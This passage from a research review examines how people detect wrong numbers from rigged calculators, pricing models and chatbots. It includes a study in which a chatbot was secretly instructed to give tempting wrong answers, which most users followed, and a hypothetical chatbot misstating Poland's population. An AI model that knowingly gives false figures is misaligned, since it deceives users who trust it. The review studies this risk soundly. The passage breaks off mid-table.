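Boyce-Jacino and colleagues give the example of President Joe Biden, who once said a programme for Central America cost almost $800 billion when it cost $750 million. They suggest that people's impressions of large numbers are so imprecise that they overlap, and they tested whether smaller numbers would be easier to tell apart.

In the first of their four experiments, 392 Americans rated how effective a Covid-19 relief plan would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some read about a national package of either $100 billion or $2 trillion, others about a payment to each taxpayer of either $1,200 or $24,000. The larger amount was 20 times the smaller one in both cases, but it raised the average rating by about 36 points for the payments and only about 10 for the packages. People may have had other reasons to respond differently, since a national package pays for much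 more than cheques to taxpayers. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt the model above, in which a twentyfold difference is equally noticeable at any size if s stays the same. If the researchers' explanation is right, s tends to grow as amounts get larger.

The next experiment used a task with a correct answer. The researchers showed 401 people the costs of eight government programmes for three seconds each, then asked them to rank the programmes by cost from memory, with a $5 bonus for a perfect ranking. Half saw each programme's total cost, and half saw its cost per head of population, such as $2 instead of $600 million. A ranking of eight programmes contains 28 pairs, and guessing would put 14 of them in the right order on average. People who saw totals averaged 17.9 correct pairs, and those who saw costs per head averaged 19.2.

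Costs per head are also more familiar, which could explain the improvement. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 399 people and an unfamiliar unit, the "capitol dome". One dome equals $20 million, the estimated cost of the materials in the dome of the US Capitol. Domes worked just as well as costs per head. People got 19.9 pairs right with domes and 18.3 with dollars, so the smaller numbers themselves seem to have helped.

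In the last experiment, another 399 people chose which of two programmes to fund, one costing millions and the other billions. They picked the cheaper one 69% of the time when they saw costs per head and 63% when they saw totals. This tests understanding less directly, because people can have good reasons to prefer the more expensive programme, especially in the pairs that differed in more than price.

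Smaller numbers helped only slightly. When costs were given in domes, people still put almost three pairs in ten in the wrong order, even though the costs ranged from 1 dome to 750. Some of these mistakes must have come from people forgetting what they had seen for only three seconds.

### Guessing the populations of countries

In the tests described so far, people were given all the numbers. Kreis, Groß and Pachur (2024), in *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, asked people to produce numbers from their own knowledge, which is closer to what a plausibility check requires. In their first experiment, 286 German speakers aged 18 to 45 each estimated the populations of 32 countries, then placed numbers on a line from 0 to 1,000. In the second, 592 people estimated the populations of 46 countries. Half of them used the same number line, and the other half used one that ran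 to 100 million.

Kreis and colleagues measured each error on the same logarithmic scale as the model. Participants' median errors averaged 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, so a typical guess was off by a factor of about 2.3. The best participants were off by 5%, and the worst by a factor of more than ten.

We can use this to estimate s for a real quantity. Half of all guesses in a normal distribution lie within 0.67 standard deviations of the centre, so a median error of 0.36 implies an s of about 0.53, close to the 0.5 used above for an unfamiliar quantity. With a tolerance of two standard deviations, a typical participant would reject a population twice the true one only about 8% of the time, and one ten times the true one about 45% of the time. A chatbot could tell most participants that Poland has 76 million people, twice the real number, without arousing suspicion.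 These estimates all depend on the model's assumptions.

People rarely gave estimates that were obviously impossible. Only about one estimate in a thousand put a single country's population at or above that of the whole world, and some of those may have been typing errors.

In both experiments, people who placed numbers more accurately on a number line also made better estimates, but the link was weak. In the first experiment, someone who did one standard deviation better on the number line would typically be off by a factor of roughly 2.1 instead of 2.3.

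People with better number-line skill might just know more about countries, so participants in the second experiment also reported how often they had engaged with country populations before. Those who had done so more often made better estimates, and past engagement predicted accuracy more strongly than number-line skill did. With one standard deviation more engagement, the typical error fell from a factor of about 2.2 to 1.9. Number-line skill still predicted accuracy among people with the same degree of engagement. However, a single question about past interest is a rough measure of knowledge, and people who are generally more able may do better at both the number-line task and the population estimates.

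Participants placed numbers on a line ending at 100 million almost as accurately as on a line ending at 1,000, with typical errors of 7% and 6%. This seems to conflict with the finding that many people misplace a million. Kreis and colleagues suggest that participants may have mentally dropped the zeros, or that the line was easier because it stopped short of a billion. Large numbers are not always hard to place, and serious mistakes may arise mainly when people have to compare millions with billions.

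### Skill, knowledge and the habit of comparing

A general numeracy score is a poor guide to whether a particular person can judge a particular number, because someone can be good with numerals and know nothing about the quantity. A person who converts percentages easily may have no idea what a new roof costs, while a roofer who would do badly on the OECD's tests may spot a wrong quote at once. In the second experiment by Kreis and colleagues, engagement with country populations did not correlate with skill on the number line.

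None of these tests shows whether people check a number's plausibility without being asked. Participants in every test were told to calculate, rank or estimate, and in some tests they were paid for accuracy. A person reading an AI answer gets no such instruction, so many people who can score well may never use that ability on an answer that looks finished.

In other ways, the tests may understate people's sense of number. Judging a number is probably easier than producing one. Someone who cannot say how many people live in Poland may still be sure that it is more than 300,000. Most people also remember rents, journey times and food prices better than national budgets and country populations, which are further from daily life. However, people in these experiments made their estimates without first seeing a wrong answer that could pull them towards it.

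Some of these results also may not apply to the general public. The OECD surveyed whole populations, but Guay and colleagues tested students at one American university, and the budget and population experiments recruited people through websites that pay them to take part in research. A more important limit is that no one in any of these studies had to notice that a number from a machine was wrong. LaCour and colleagues tested this directly, by giving numeracy questions to the same students who used their rigged calculator.

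## Experiments with calculators programmed to give wrong answers

LaCour and colleagues ran three studies of how often students question a calculator that gives a wrong answer. The first included 240 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, and the other two included 120 and 122 students at Texas Tech University. The students believed they were helping to test a tutoring program. They took a numeracy test and solved problems with an optional on-screen calculator.

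The calculator worked normally on four of the first six problems, so students had time to get used to it. It inflated the answers to the third problem, about the grandmother's age, and the fifth, about tuition. In the tuition problem, Shelby had paid $6,766 for four courses of three credit hours each, and students had to work out the price of one credit hour. The right answer is about $564. Half of the students read the problems as short stories like this one, and the other half saw only the arithmetic, such as 6,766 divided by 12.

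Half of the Lafayette students, 120 in all, had a calculator that was always right. Of these, 97.5% gave the right age and 87% the right tuition, so most students knew how to set up both problems. They hardly ever questioned a right answer. Only two typed the age problem in a second time, and nobody did so for tuition.

LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious of a wrong answer if they overrode the calculator or typed the problem in again. Overriding meant typing in the whole problem, seeing the wrong result and entering the right one instead. The researchers separately noted which students mentioned doubts about the calculator in a feedback box at the end.

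| Error and incentive | Suspicious of the age | Suspicious of the tuition | Reported doubts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% added | 20 of 94 (21%) | 8 of 109 (7%) | 4 of 120 (3%) |
| 120% added | 53 of 87 (61%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 47 of 120 (39%) |
| 120% added, prize for good performance | 53 of 96 (55%) | 28 of 94 (30%) | 54 of 122 (44%) |

The first two columns of results cover only students who typed the whole problem into the calculator. Between a fifth and just over a quarter of students did not do this for the age problem. Many of them presumably subtracted in their heads and so never saw the wrong answer.

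The percentages in the table are calculated from the counts, because two that LaCour and colleagues print for the prize study don't match them. They print 52% for the age and 38% for the tuition, but the counts work out to 55% and 30%. They also print two birth years for the grandmother, 1942 and 1945. Only 1942 fits an answer of 114, because the calculator adds 120%, which turns a true age of 52 into 114. A birth year of 1945 would have produced 108. Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019) reported that 47% of students showed no suspicion of the 114, but the counts work out to 39% without a prize and 45% with one.

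These figures may overstate how many students ultimately rejected the wrong answer, because retyping the problem produced the same wrong result and some students may then have accepted it. But the first two columns leave out any student who found the number odd and did nothing about it.

### Why the grandmother's age stood out

The 15% error gave an ordinary age, 60, so the 20 students who questioned it probably did at least part of the subtraction. The last digit alone is enough to reveal the error, because 4 minus 2 is 2, not 0. Some students evidently catch errors by doing arithmetic, and a plausibility check can only add to the number of students who catch them.

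LaCour and colleagues chose the 120% error after testing errors that added 30%, 60%, 90% and 120% in pilot studies with 61 students. Only the 120% error made students much more suspicious. On the age problem, the smaller errors would have made the grandmother 68, 83 and 99, which are all possible ages, so suspicion seems to have risen only when the answer passed a hard limit. But 61 students is a very small sample for comparing four error sizes, and the pilots could easily have missed a more gradual rise in suspicion.

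The wording of the problems mattered a great deal once the errors were large. In the 120% study without a prize, the odds of suspicion were about eight times as high for students who read the stories as for students who saw bare sums. Odds eight times as high would, for example, raise a 38% chance to 83%. The estimate is rough, and the data fit anything from about three to 24 times.

LaCour and colleagues then compared all three studies, leaving out some Lafayette students whose calculator had responded slowly. Students were more suspicious of the 120% errors than of the 15% errors. But when the analysis allowed the effect of wording to differ between studies, nearly all of that increase came from students who read the stories. Students who saw bare sums were not measurably more suspicious of the larger errors.

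Both groups saw the same numbers, but few of the students who saw "1,994 minus 1,942" seem to have realised that the answer was impossible. Those who read about a grandmother did not need to reason about the subtraction, because they already knew how long people live. Users apparently notice a large error only if it conflicts with something they already have in mind.

The evidence for this interaction has two weaknesses. The estimate for bare sums is imprecise, so the larger error could have roughly tripled the odds that students given bare sums became suspicious. The 15% study also took place at a different university from the other two, so LaCour and colleagues did not randomly assign students to small and large errors. The evidence for a difference between stories and bare sums within each 120% study is stronger, because they randomly assigned the wording.

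### Errors that break a rule of arithmetic

In the two Texas Tech studies, LaCour and colleagues added two problems in which the wrong answer broke a simple rule. When students multiplied −9 by −7, the calculator showed −63 instead of 63, and when they multiplied 0.5 by 0.9, it showed 3.45 instead of 0.45.

| Wrong answer | Suspicious, no prize | Suspicious, prize |
|---|---|---|
| −63 for −9 × −7 | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
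| 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9 | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

The researchers had expected students to notice these errors more often than errors of size, but the students did not. In the study without a prize, more students caught the wrong sign than the wrong product, perhaps because students practise the rule that two negatives make a positive until it is nearly automatic. The comparison with errors of size is imperfect, however, because an age of 114 also breaks a rule.

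In the prize study, students were about equally suspicious of the two answers, yet the published statistical model shows an enormous difference between them, with a standard error of zero. A standard error of zero usually means the software failed to fit the model properly, so the raw counts are more reliable.

LaCour and colleagues also gave students a problem with no rigged answer, which was to simplify −5.25². By convention, this means squaring 5.25 and then making the result negative. Only 7 of 120 students got it right in one study and 9 of 122 in the other. Most students correctly multiplied 5.25 by itself on the calculator but gave a positive answer because they believed that the square applied to the minus sign too. As with the mistaken £25,000 ISA allowance, users can't catch an error by judging plausibility if they already believe it.

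### Being able to notice and actually noticing

The tuition problem shows most clearly that people can miss an error they have the means to catch. The calculator, programmed to add 120% to the correct answer, gave about $1,240 per credit hour. At that price, Shelby's 12 credit hours would have cost $14,880, more than twice the $6,766 in the question. Rough arithmetic is enough to catch the error, since even ten hours at $1,200 would cost $12,000. When no prize was offered, 94 of the 110 students who used the calculator for this problem showed no suspicion.

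Most of these students probably understood how the price, the hours and the total were related. Students whose calculator was always right usually solved the problem, which required dividing the total by the number of hours. To check the answer, a student has to multiply it by the number of hours and compare the result with the total. But a student may not think to do this when the answer is $1,240, because that doesn't look odd to someone who doesn't know what a credit hour costs.

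The tuition answer and the grandmother's age were both wrong by a factor of about 2.2, but only a quarter as many students questioned the tuition answer. In the detection model, this corresponds to students being less certain about the price of a credit hour than about a plausible age for a grandmother. The model leaves out the fact that students could have removed most of that uncertainty in a few seconds using numbers on the screen.

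Catching the calculator in one error did little to make students check its later answers. In the 120% study without a prize, 81 students used the calculator for both the grandmother's age and the tuition problem. At least 47 of them questioned the age of 114, but no more than 16 questioned the tuition two problems later, which was wrong by just as much. So at least 31 students questioned the age but not the tuition. Across the three studies, students who had become suspicious were no less likely to use the calculator for later problems.

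Schoolchildren make similar mistakes without a calculator. In *Number Sense and Nonsense*, Markovits, Hershkowitz and Bruckheimer told sixth and seventh graders that a ten-year-old boy was 1.5 metres tall and asked how tall he would be at twenty. About a third answered 3 metres. When the researchers asked whether a man can be 3 metres tall, the children said definitely not. They knew the limit but did not apply it to a number they had just worked out. The researchers explain that pupils learn to check whether they have carried out a procedure correctly, and then assume that the result must be right.

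In other cases, people are unable to judge the number. Only 29% of the pupils who had had no special lessons could give a reasonable speed for a plane from London to New York, even though Markovits and colleagues accepted anything from 500 to 1,500 kilometres per hour. New Zealand's national school monitoring project (NEMP) found something similar for pure arithmetic. In NEMP's *Missing the Point*, Year 8 pupils saw the digits that a calculator had produced for 786 divided by 13, learned that it had failed to show the decimal point, and had to put the point in. Only 44% put it after the first two digits, to make about 60 rather than 6 or 600, even though they all knew exactly what kind of error they were correcting.

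The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A pupil who cannot tell whether 786 divided by 13 is nearer 60 or 600 needs better number skills or outside information, while a student who accepts $1,240 per credit hour mainly needs a reason to check the figure by multiplying.

### Numeracy, delays and prizes

In all three studies, students with higher numeracy were more likely to be suspicious. LaCour and colleagues asked students 28 numeracy questions, and each additional correct answer went with about 13% to 27% higher odds of suspicion. The average student in the first two studies answered about half of the questions correctly. A student who answered four or five more correctly would have had roughly two to three times the odds of questioning a wrong answer.

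But more numerate students were no less likely to use the calculator, even for calculations as easy as −9 times −7. Only three of the 482 students never used it. Numeracy therefore seems to have helped students react to wrong answers, but it did not lead them to do the calculations themselves. The studies cannot show that numeracy itself caused the difference, since more numerate students may also be more careful or more confident in their own judgment.

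In the 15% study, LaCour and colleagues also delayed the calculator's answers by four seconds for half of the students. They hoped these students would use the time to make a rough estimate to compare with the answer. The delay made no detectable difference. This may be weak evidence about delays in general, because so few students noticed the 15% errors that even a useful delay's effect would have been hard to detect. The students also weren't required to estimate while they waited.

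In the last study, the researchers announced a draw in which 12 of the top 15% of performers would win a $5 gift card. Students in this study averaged 16.6 on the numeracy questions, compared with 14.4 in the earlier studies. LaCour and colleagues take this as a sign that the prize motivated the students, though the earlier average includes students from the other university. Overall, students were not significantly more suspicious than those in the 120% study without a prize.

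The results may have differed between the two problems. Suspicion of the age fell slightly, from 61% to 55%, while suspicion of the tuition doubled, from 15% to 30%. In a simple comparison of the tuition counts, chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in a hundred. Possibly, extra effort helps when a check requires a calculation but adds little when the answer is absurd at first sight. But this comparison was chosen after the results were known, and the two groups took part in separate studies, so the difference needs a proper test.

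### Noticing a conflict and trusting the calculator anyway

A person who notices that a calculator's answer conflicts with their own still has to decide which one is wrong. *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation* (Craghead, 1991) describes a 1980 experiment in which Robert Reys and colleagues selected students and adults who were good at estimating and had them check their estimates on a calculator programmed to give wrong answers. The participants usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed that their own estimate was wrong.

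Making an estimate before seeing the wrong answer, as in a deliberate check, did not protect these people from accepting it. This agrees with LaCour and colleagues' conclusion that people readily defer to a calculator. It also makes the link between numeracy and suspicion less reassuring, since even people chosen for their skill usually accepted the wrong answer. Craghead gives no counts or error sizes, so we can't tell whether they would also have accepted an answer as absurd as a grandmother aged 114.

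LaCour and colleagues cite two later studies that used rigged calculators to test how much highly numerate people defer to a calculator. One is Reys (1984), *Developing Computational Estimation Materials for the Middle Grades*, the final report of a project that wrote estimation lessons for grades 6 to 8. The other is a 1998 study of college students by Bob Glasgow and Barbara Reys. Its title refers to the "authority" of the calculator in students' minds.

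Students also say they would defer to a calculator. McCulloch, Kenney and Keene (2013), in *What to Trust*, asked 111 American high-school students taking advanced calculus to imagine that their graphing calculator disagreed with an answer they had worked out themselves. Sixty said they would trust the calculator, 39 their own answer, and 12 did not choose. Students whose teachers rated them stronger in mathematics were no more likely to trust their own work. Such stated intentions are weaker evidence than observed behavior, but the students' reasons help to explain the experiments.

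The most common reason students gave for trusting the calculator was that people make careless mistakes. One student wrote, "I'd try to change my work to match the calculator answer." Many of those who trusted their own answer also suspected human error, thinking they might have pressed a wrong button. Some students mentioned the calculator's limits, but far more thought about their own mistakes.

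Ordinary calculators almost never get simple arithmetic wrong, so an odd result nearly always comes from a typing error or a mistake in the user's own estimate. Typing the problem in again is a good way to find out which. In these experiments, the rigged calculators gave the same wrong answer the second time, which with an ordinary calculator would be strong evidence that the answer was right. Some of the students who accepted the wrong answer were therefore reasoning well from what they knew about calculators.

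### Students, low stakes and a trusted device

Calculators' long record of reliability is the main reason to be cautious about applying these results to AI. Chatbots make mistakes far more often than calculators do, and many users know this, so people may be quicker to blame the machine for an odd number. But unlike the on-screen calculator, a chatbot can also give a fluent explanation for a wrong number, which may make it more convincing. Only experiments with chatbots can show which effect is stronger.

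The stakes were also very low. Students took part for course credit, and the most a wrong answer could lose them was a chance at $5, in the last study. They thought they were testing unfinished software, which may have made some readier to suspect a fault and others more willing to ignore one. People may check more carefully when their own money or health is at risk, but the prize was too small to test that.

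All the participants in the three studies were university students, and roughly 15% did not know offhand how to work out a 15% tip on a $21 bill. Older adults may have done more sums by hand and may have a better idea of what things cost, but LaCour and colleagues did not test them.

The narrow choice of problems is a more serious limitation. No student saw more than four rigged answers, and only the age and tuition problems came in both wordings. Detection rates for 120% errors ranged from 15% to 61% depending on the problem and the study, so a different pair of problems could have given different figures. An average detection rate for calculator errors would therefore mean little, even for errors of one size.

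## Experiments in which people weigh a numerical estimate against their own

The students with the rigged calculator could only accept its answer or override it, because a sum has one right answer. But many numbers from AI are estimates, such as an apartment's future sale price, and a person who doubts one can settle on a figure between the AI's and their own. Psychologists have measured such compromises for decades, mostly with advice that seemed to come from other people.

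### Measuring how far people follow advice

Their standard method is the judge-advisor design. A participant, the "judge", makes a first estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the gap that the participant closed:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that two cities are 800 kilometres apart, sees advice of 1,200, and changes the guess to 900. The weight given to the advice is (900 − 800) / (1,200 − 800), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person kept the first estimate, 0.5 that they averaged the two, and 1 that they adopted the advice. The measure is unreliable when the advice is very close to the first estimate. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, gives the example of a switch from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which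 gives a weight of −69.3.

These experiments can measure plausibility checks because they record what people believed before they saw the number. If people judge advice by comparing it with their own estimate, they should give less weight to advice that is further from it. Low weight alone doesn't show that they are making this comparison, since people tend to discount all advice. In one study described in Yaniv and Milyavsky's *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, people moved only 20% to 30% of the way towards the advice. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. People might therefore give more weight to a chatbot that explains its figure than they gave to these advisors.

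### Distant advice gets less weight, but not much less

In two experiments that Ilan Yaniv reported in 2004, participants estimated the dates of historical events and then received advice that was near their first estimate, at an intermediate distance from it or far from it. They gave the near advice the most weight and the far advice the least.

Yaniv and Milyavsky found a similar pattern with several advisors at once. They asked 170 students for the dates of 24 events, then showed each student two, four or eight estimates by other students. The final answers suggested that students mostly ignored the opinions furthest from their own and combined the rest.

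In 1966, Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko gave people a message that recommended anywhere from eight hours of sleep per night down to an absurd zero. As the recommended amount fell, people moved their own views a smaller share of the way towards it. They also thought of more counterarguments and became more inclined to disparage the source.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, objected that Yaniv's three categories were too coarse to show how the weight people give advice changes with its distance from their own estimate. They ran six experiments with 344 people, most of them students, who estimated distances between European capitals, the calories in foods, or the dates of events in German history. A computer generated the advice by moving each participant's first estimate up or down, usually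 by 5% to 150%. Participants thought the advice came from other people.

In all six experiments, people gave little weight to very near advice, more to moderately distant advice, and then slightly less as the distance grew further. The pooled results put the peak at a distance of about 64%. The weights below are calculated from the equation that Schultze and colleagues fitted to all six experiments, for a person whose first estimate is 100:

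| Advice | Weight of advice | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0.15 | 101 |
| 130 | 0.30 | 109 |
| 164 | 0.32 | 120 |
| 200 | 0.31 | 131 |
| 250 | 0.27 | 140 |

People gave near advice little weight, but not out of suspicion. When the advice was closest, people in two of the experiments kept their first estimate about 80% of the time, apparently because they saw no real difference between the numbers. They also became more confident in that estimate. The added confidence is justified only if the two estimates are independent. The saver's memory of the old deposit limit and the chatbot's answer may not be independent, since both could come from the same outdated leaflets.

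The evidence that people discount advice far from their own estimates is weak. Beyond the peak, the weight they gave the advice fell in every experiment, but the fall was statistically significant in only three and not in the pooled data. The weight also fell so slowly that people still changed their estimates by more as the advice became more distant. In the table, advice of 250 gets less weight than advice of 164 but shifts the estimate twice as far.

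Some people ignored advice that was far from their own estimate. In the third experiment, participants learned that their advisor had ranked either 7th or 78th out of 100 people on the same task. When the advice was at least moderately far from their own estimate, they ignored the better advisor about 20% of the time and the worse one almost twice as often. So people usually moved towards a distant number even when they knew the advisor had done poorly.

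### When the advice is wrong by a factor of ten

Suppose the true value is 100, the user's first estimate is also 100, and an AI system answers 1,000. If the user gives this answer a weight of 0.27, the table's figure for the most distant advice, the final estimate is 100 + 0.27 × 900, or 343. The user has moved only about a quarter of the way toward the AI's answer but is now wrong by a factor of 3.4. Even a weight of 0.1 would nearly double the estimate, to 190. To stay within 10% of the truth, the user would have to reject the answer almost completely, giving it a weight of no more than about 0.01.

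An answer ten times too small changes the estimate less. At a weight of 0.27, an answer of 10 would lower an estimate of 100 only to about 76.

We don't know how much weight people would give to a tenfold error. The fitted equation is based on advice that was at most two and a half times the first estimate, and the decline in weight it describes may be due to chance. If the equation also held for advice further from the first estimate, the weight would reach zero when the advice was nearly five times that estimate, and people would ignore anything larger.

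Schultze and colleagues also kept absurd numbers out of their experiments. In the first one, if the advice would have been below 25 kilometres or above 7,500, the computer showed a random believable distance instead, and the researchers left that answer out of the analysis. They did not lower any estimate by more than 75%, because the result would have looked unrealistic. Participants therefore seldom or never saw the kind of number a plausibility check catches best. LaCour and colleagues' pilot studies suggest that suspicion may jump once a number passes a hard limit, which a smooth curve would not predict.

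An average can also combine very different reactions. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* found that people tended either to adopt a language model's number or to ignore it. An average weight of 0.27 could therefore mean that about three in four users keep their own estimate of 100 and the rest accept the model's 1,000. If the question were about the dose of a medicine, about a quarter of users would have a figure ten times too high.

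### Pricing apartments with a flawed model

Unlike most of these experiments, the four in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could spot a particular mistake. The 3,800 participants, recruited online, estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a simple statistical model.

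One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Another version used eight features, and the researchers adjusted it to give nearly the same prices. For each version, some participants saw the calculation and others saw only the price. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

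The model worked reasonably well on ordinary apartments but overvalued extra bathrooms. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model valued it at $1,516,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.5 million. They could have noticed that the layout was odd and that the model was adding $1,050,000 for the bathrooms.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, 252 of whom had no model. The others saw how well the model estimated the prices of ten apartments, then went through twelve new ones, with the odd layouts at the end. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's price estimate, saw the actual estimate, and then gave their own.

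The researchers had expected people who saw the model's calculation to be better at correcting its mistakes, but they were worse. With the two-feature model, people who saw the calculation priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.48 million on average, about $20,000 below the model's price. People who saw only the model's price averaged $1.36 million, about $140,000 below it. With the eight-feature model, the averages were $1.38 million with the calculation and $1.25 million without it.

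New York's high prices did not explain the result. In the second experiment, the researchers divided all prices by ten to resemble typical American ones and recruited 750 new people. The model valued the same apartment at about $150,000. People who saw the calculation estimated $146,000 and $136,000 on average for the two versions, compared with $132,000 and $122,000 for people who didn't.

These corrections are small, but the error may also have been fairly small. The invented apartment has no true price, but in the researchers' data, a one-bedroom apartment of 750 square feet with two bathrooms sold for $649,000, and one of 788 square feet with one bathroom sold for $1.17 million. If the invented apartment would have sold within that range, the error was a factor of about 1.3 to 2.3. Under the detection model, people who are unsure of a quantity will usually miss errors of that size.

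The researchers also showed participants the two-bathroom apartment, which the two-feature model overvalued by 83%. People who had a model corrected part of this error, but their estimates were still further from the true price than those of people who had no model.

### Estimating first, and warning people

The third experiment used the judge-advisor design. About 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw the model, then went through them again with its prices. This time, people who saw the calculation corrected the large errors about as well as people who did not.

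On the ten ordinary apartments, the average weight of advice was between 0.55 and 0.64, roughly twice the peak in Schultze and colleagues' pooled results. Participants may have relied more on the advice because they knew little about New York property. When the researchers labelled the same advice as coming from a "human expert", the weight was 0.61, so people did not favor either source.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why showing the calculation no longer had an effect. First, people who saw the calculation may have had so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout, whereas estimating the price first made them study each apartment. Second, participants in the earlier experiments had guessed the model's price before giving their own estimate. Those who saw the calculation guessed more accurately, so when the model overpriced an apartment, their guesses were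 higher and may have raised their own estimates through anchoring.

In the fourth experiment, 800 people priced apartments without guessing the model's answer first. Half of them saw a warning beside each oddly laid out apartment that it might be an outlier. The researchers also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The table shows the average prices people gave:

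| Apartment | Model's price | Calculation shown, no warning | Calculation hidden, no warning | Calculation shown, warning | Calculation hidden, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.52 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.14 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

As before, people who saw the calculation and got no warning corrected less than those who did not see it, even though nobody had guessed the model's price beforehand. Anchoring on such a guess therefore cannot be the whole explanation. With a warning, both groups corrected more, and the remaining difference between them could be due to chance. This supports the idea that the calculation had distracted people from the layout, though the researchers did not record where people looked or what they were thinking.

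The warning did not indicate that the price was too high, or by how much. People who saw it still priced the larger apartment at about 85% of the model's figure. Such a warning also requires a system that can detect unusual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to do this, but it would not help with errors in ordinary cases.

For AI answers, the finding about calculations may matter more than the one about warnings, because chatbots often show their working. In this experiment, seeing the working made people less likely to correct the result, even though the working was only a three-line sum with a visible flaw. The finding may not apply to chatbots, however, because their written explanations differ from a price formula and the participants could not ask the model questions.

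### Does distance matter in the same way for AI advice?

Recent studies give only indirect evidence. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested how people responded when an AI system recommended a ranking that differed from their own. The further apart the two rankings were, the less correct people thought the advice was, though the link was modest (a correlation of −0.23). Distance was also related to every measure of how much people changed their decisions, partly because someone who already agrees with the advice has nothing to change. People may therefore doubt distant advice and still be influenced by it, as in the experiments by Schultze and colleagues. However, a ranking cannot be absurdly wrong by orders of magnitude, as a price can.

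In an online game reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people made forecasts for a city, received numerical advice, and then revised their forecasts. When the advice came from two sources, both labelled as AI, people on average gave their own forecast about a third of the weight and divided the rest between the two sources. These averages show that people don't simply defer to AI, but they don't show whether people give less weight to AI answers that are further from their own.

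Medical evidence from before chatbots became common goes against the distance pattern. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave general practitioners descriptions of imaginary patients, along with cancer risks from a real, validated calculator. On average, the doctors weighted the calculator and their own judgement equally, and the calculator's influence did not fall substantially when the two conflicted. This may be sensible with a validated tool, but it would give doctors little protection if the tool made a large mistake.

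### The cost of discounting good advice

When the user's own estimate is the wrong one, discounting the AI's answer throws away good information.

Suppose that the two estimates err independently and that neither tends to be too high or too low. Let s be the standard deviation of the user's errors and a that of the AI's. The most accurate average then gives the advice this weight:

best weight = s² / (s² + a²)

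If the AI's errors are typically half the size of the user's, the best weight to give the AI's estimate is 0.8. A weight of 0.3, about the highest in the pooled results above, is best only if the AI's errors are typically about one and a half times as large as the user's. Many lay users asking about unfamiliar quantities make larger errors than the AI does.

This can easily happen with population estimates, which were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.3 in the data Kreis and colleagues collected. If someone thinks Poland has 16 million people and hears the correct figure, 38 million, that figure is 137% above their own, almost as distant as the furthest advice Schultze and colleagues used. Their pooled equation gives the correct figure a weight of about 0.28, so this person would settle on roughly 22 million.

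On ten ordinary apartments in the first apartment experiment, people without a model were wrong by an average of $331,000, and people with one by between $232,000 and $248,000. The model's own errors on these apartments averaged about $180,000, so people added roughly $50,000 or more to their average error by departing from it. Departing from the model let them correct part of its mistakes on apartments with odd layouts, but they also did so on ordinary apartments, where its estimates were usually better than theirs.

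Even so, partial use of advice is much better than none. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked 643 people to price apartments from the same New York data and then review their estimates. Those who saw a machine's estimates during the review changed their answers more often and ended up more accurate than those who reviewed their answers one by one without help.

People also tend to favor their own opinions on questions unrelated to property prices. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* notes that people often underweight valuable advice, although they partly account for the adviser's reliability. In the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, researcher Joshua Zonca says that advice sometimes deserves more weight than one's own first opinion but often does not get it.

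Yaniv and Milyavsky compared two rules for handling several opinions, one that drops those furthest from the judge's own estimate and one that drops those furthest from the group's consensus. Dropping opinions far from the consensus produced more accurate answers. This suggests that a user who is surprised by an AI's figure can judge it better by looking for other estimates before deciding whether to discount it, as long as they don't all come from the same source.

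## Experiments with chatbots that give wrong answers

Since 2023, several research groups have given people chatbots that the researchers knew would get certain questions wrong, then counted how many people accepted the errors. The results depend a good deal on people's own intuition, which sometimes suggests the same wrong number as the chatbot and sometimes suggests nothing.

### When intuition agrees with the wrong answer

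Some questions make almost everyone think of a wrong number first. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, but most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. The question comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005 to measure whether people question the first answer that occurs to them.

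A plausibility check does more harm than good on these questions. In the detection model, people's guesses centre on the truth, but here many guesses centre on the wrong answer, so it seems more plausible than the right one, however large the error is. In another question from the test, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. Many people say 100 minutes, which is 20 times the correct answer of five minutes.

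In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven questions of this kind in three experiments. These experiments and a small online repeat of the first produced 9,593 answers from 1,372 people. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside each question, and people could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation in both cases.

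In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The others consulted a chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

| Chatbot | Questions answered correctly |
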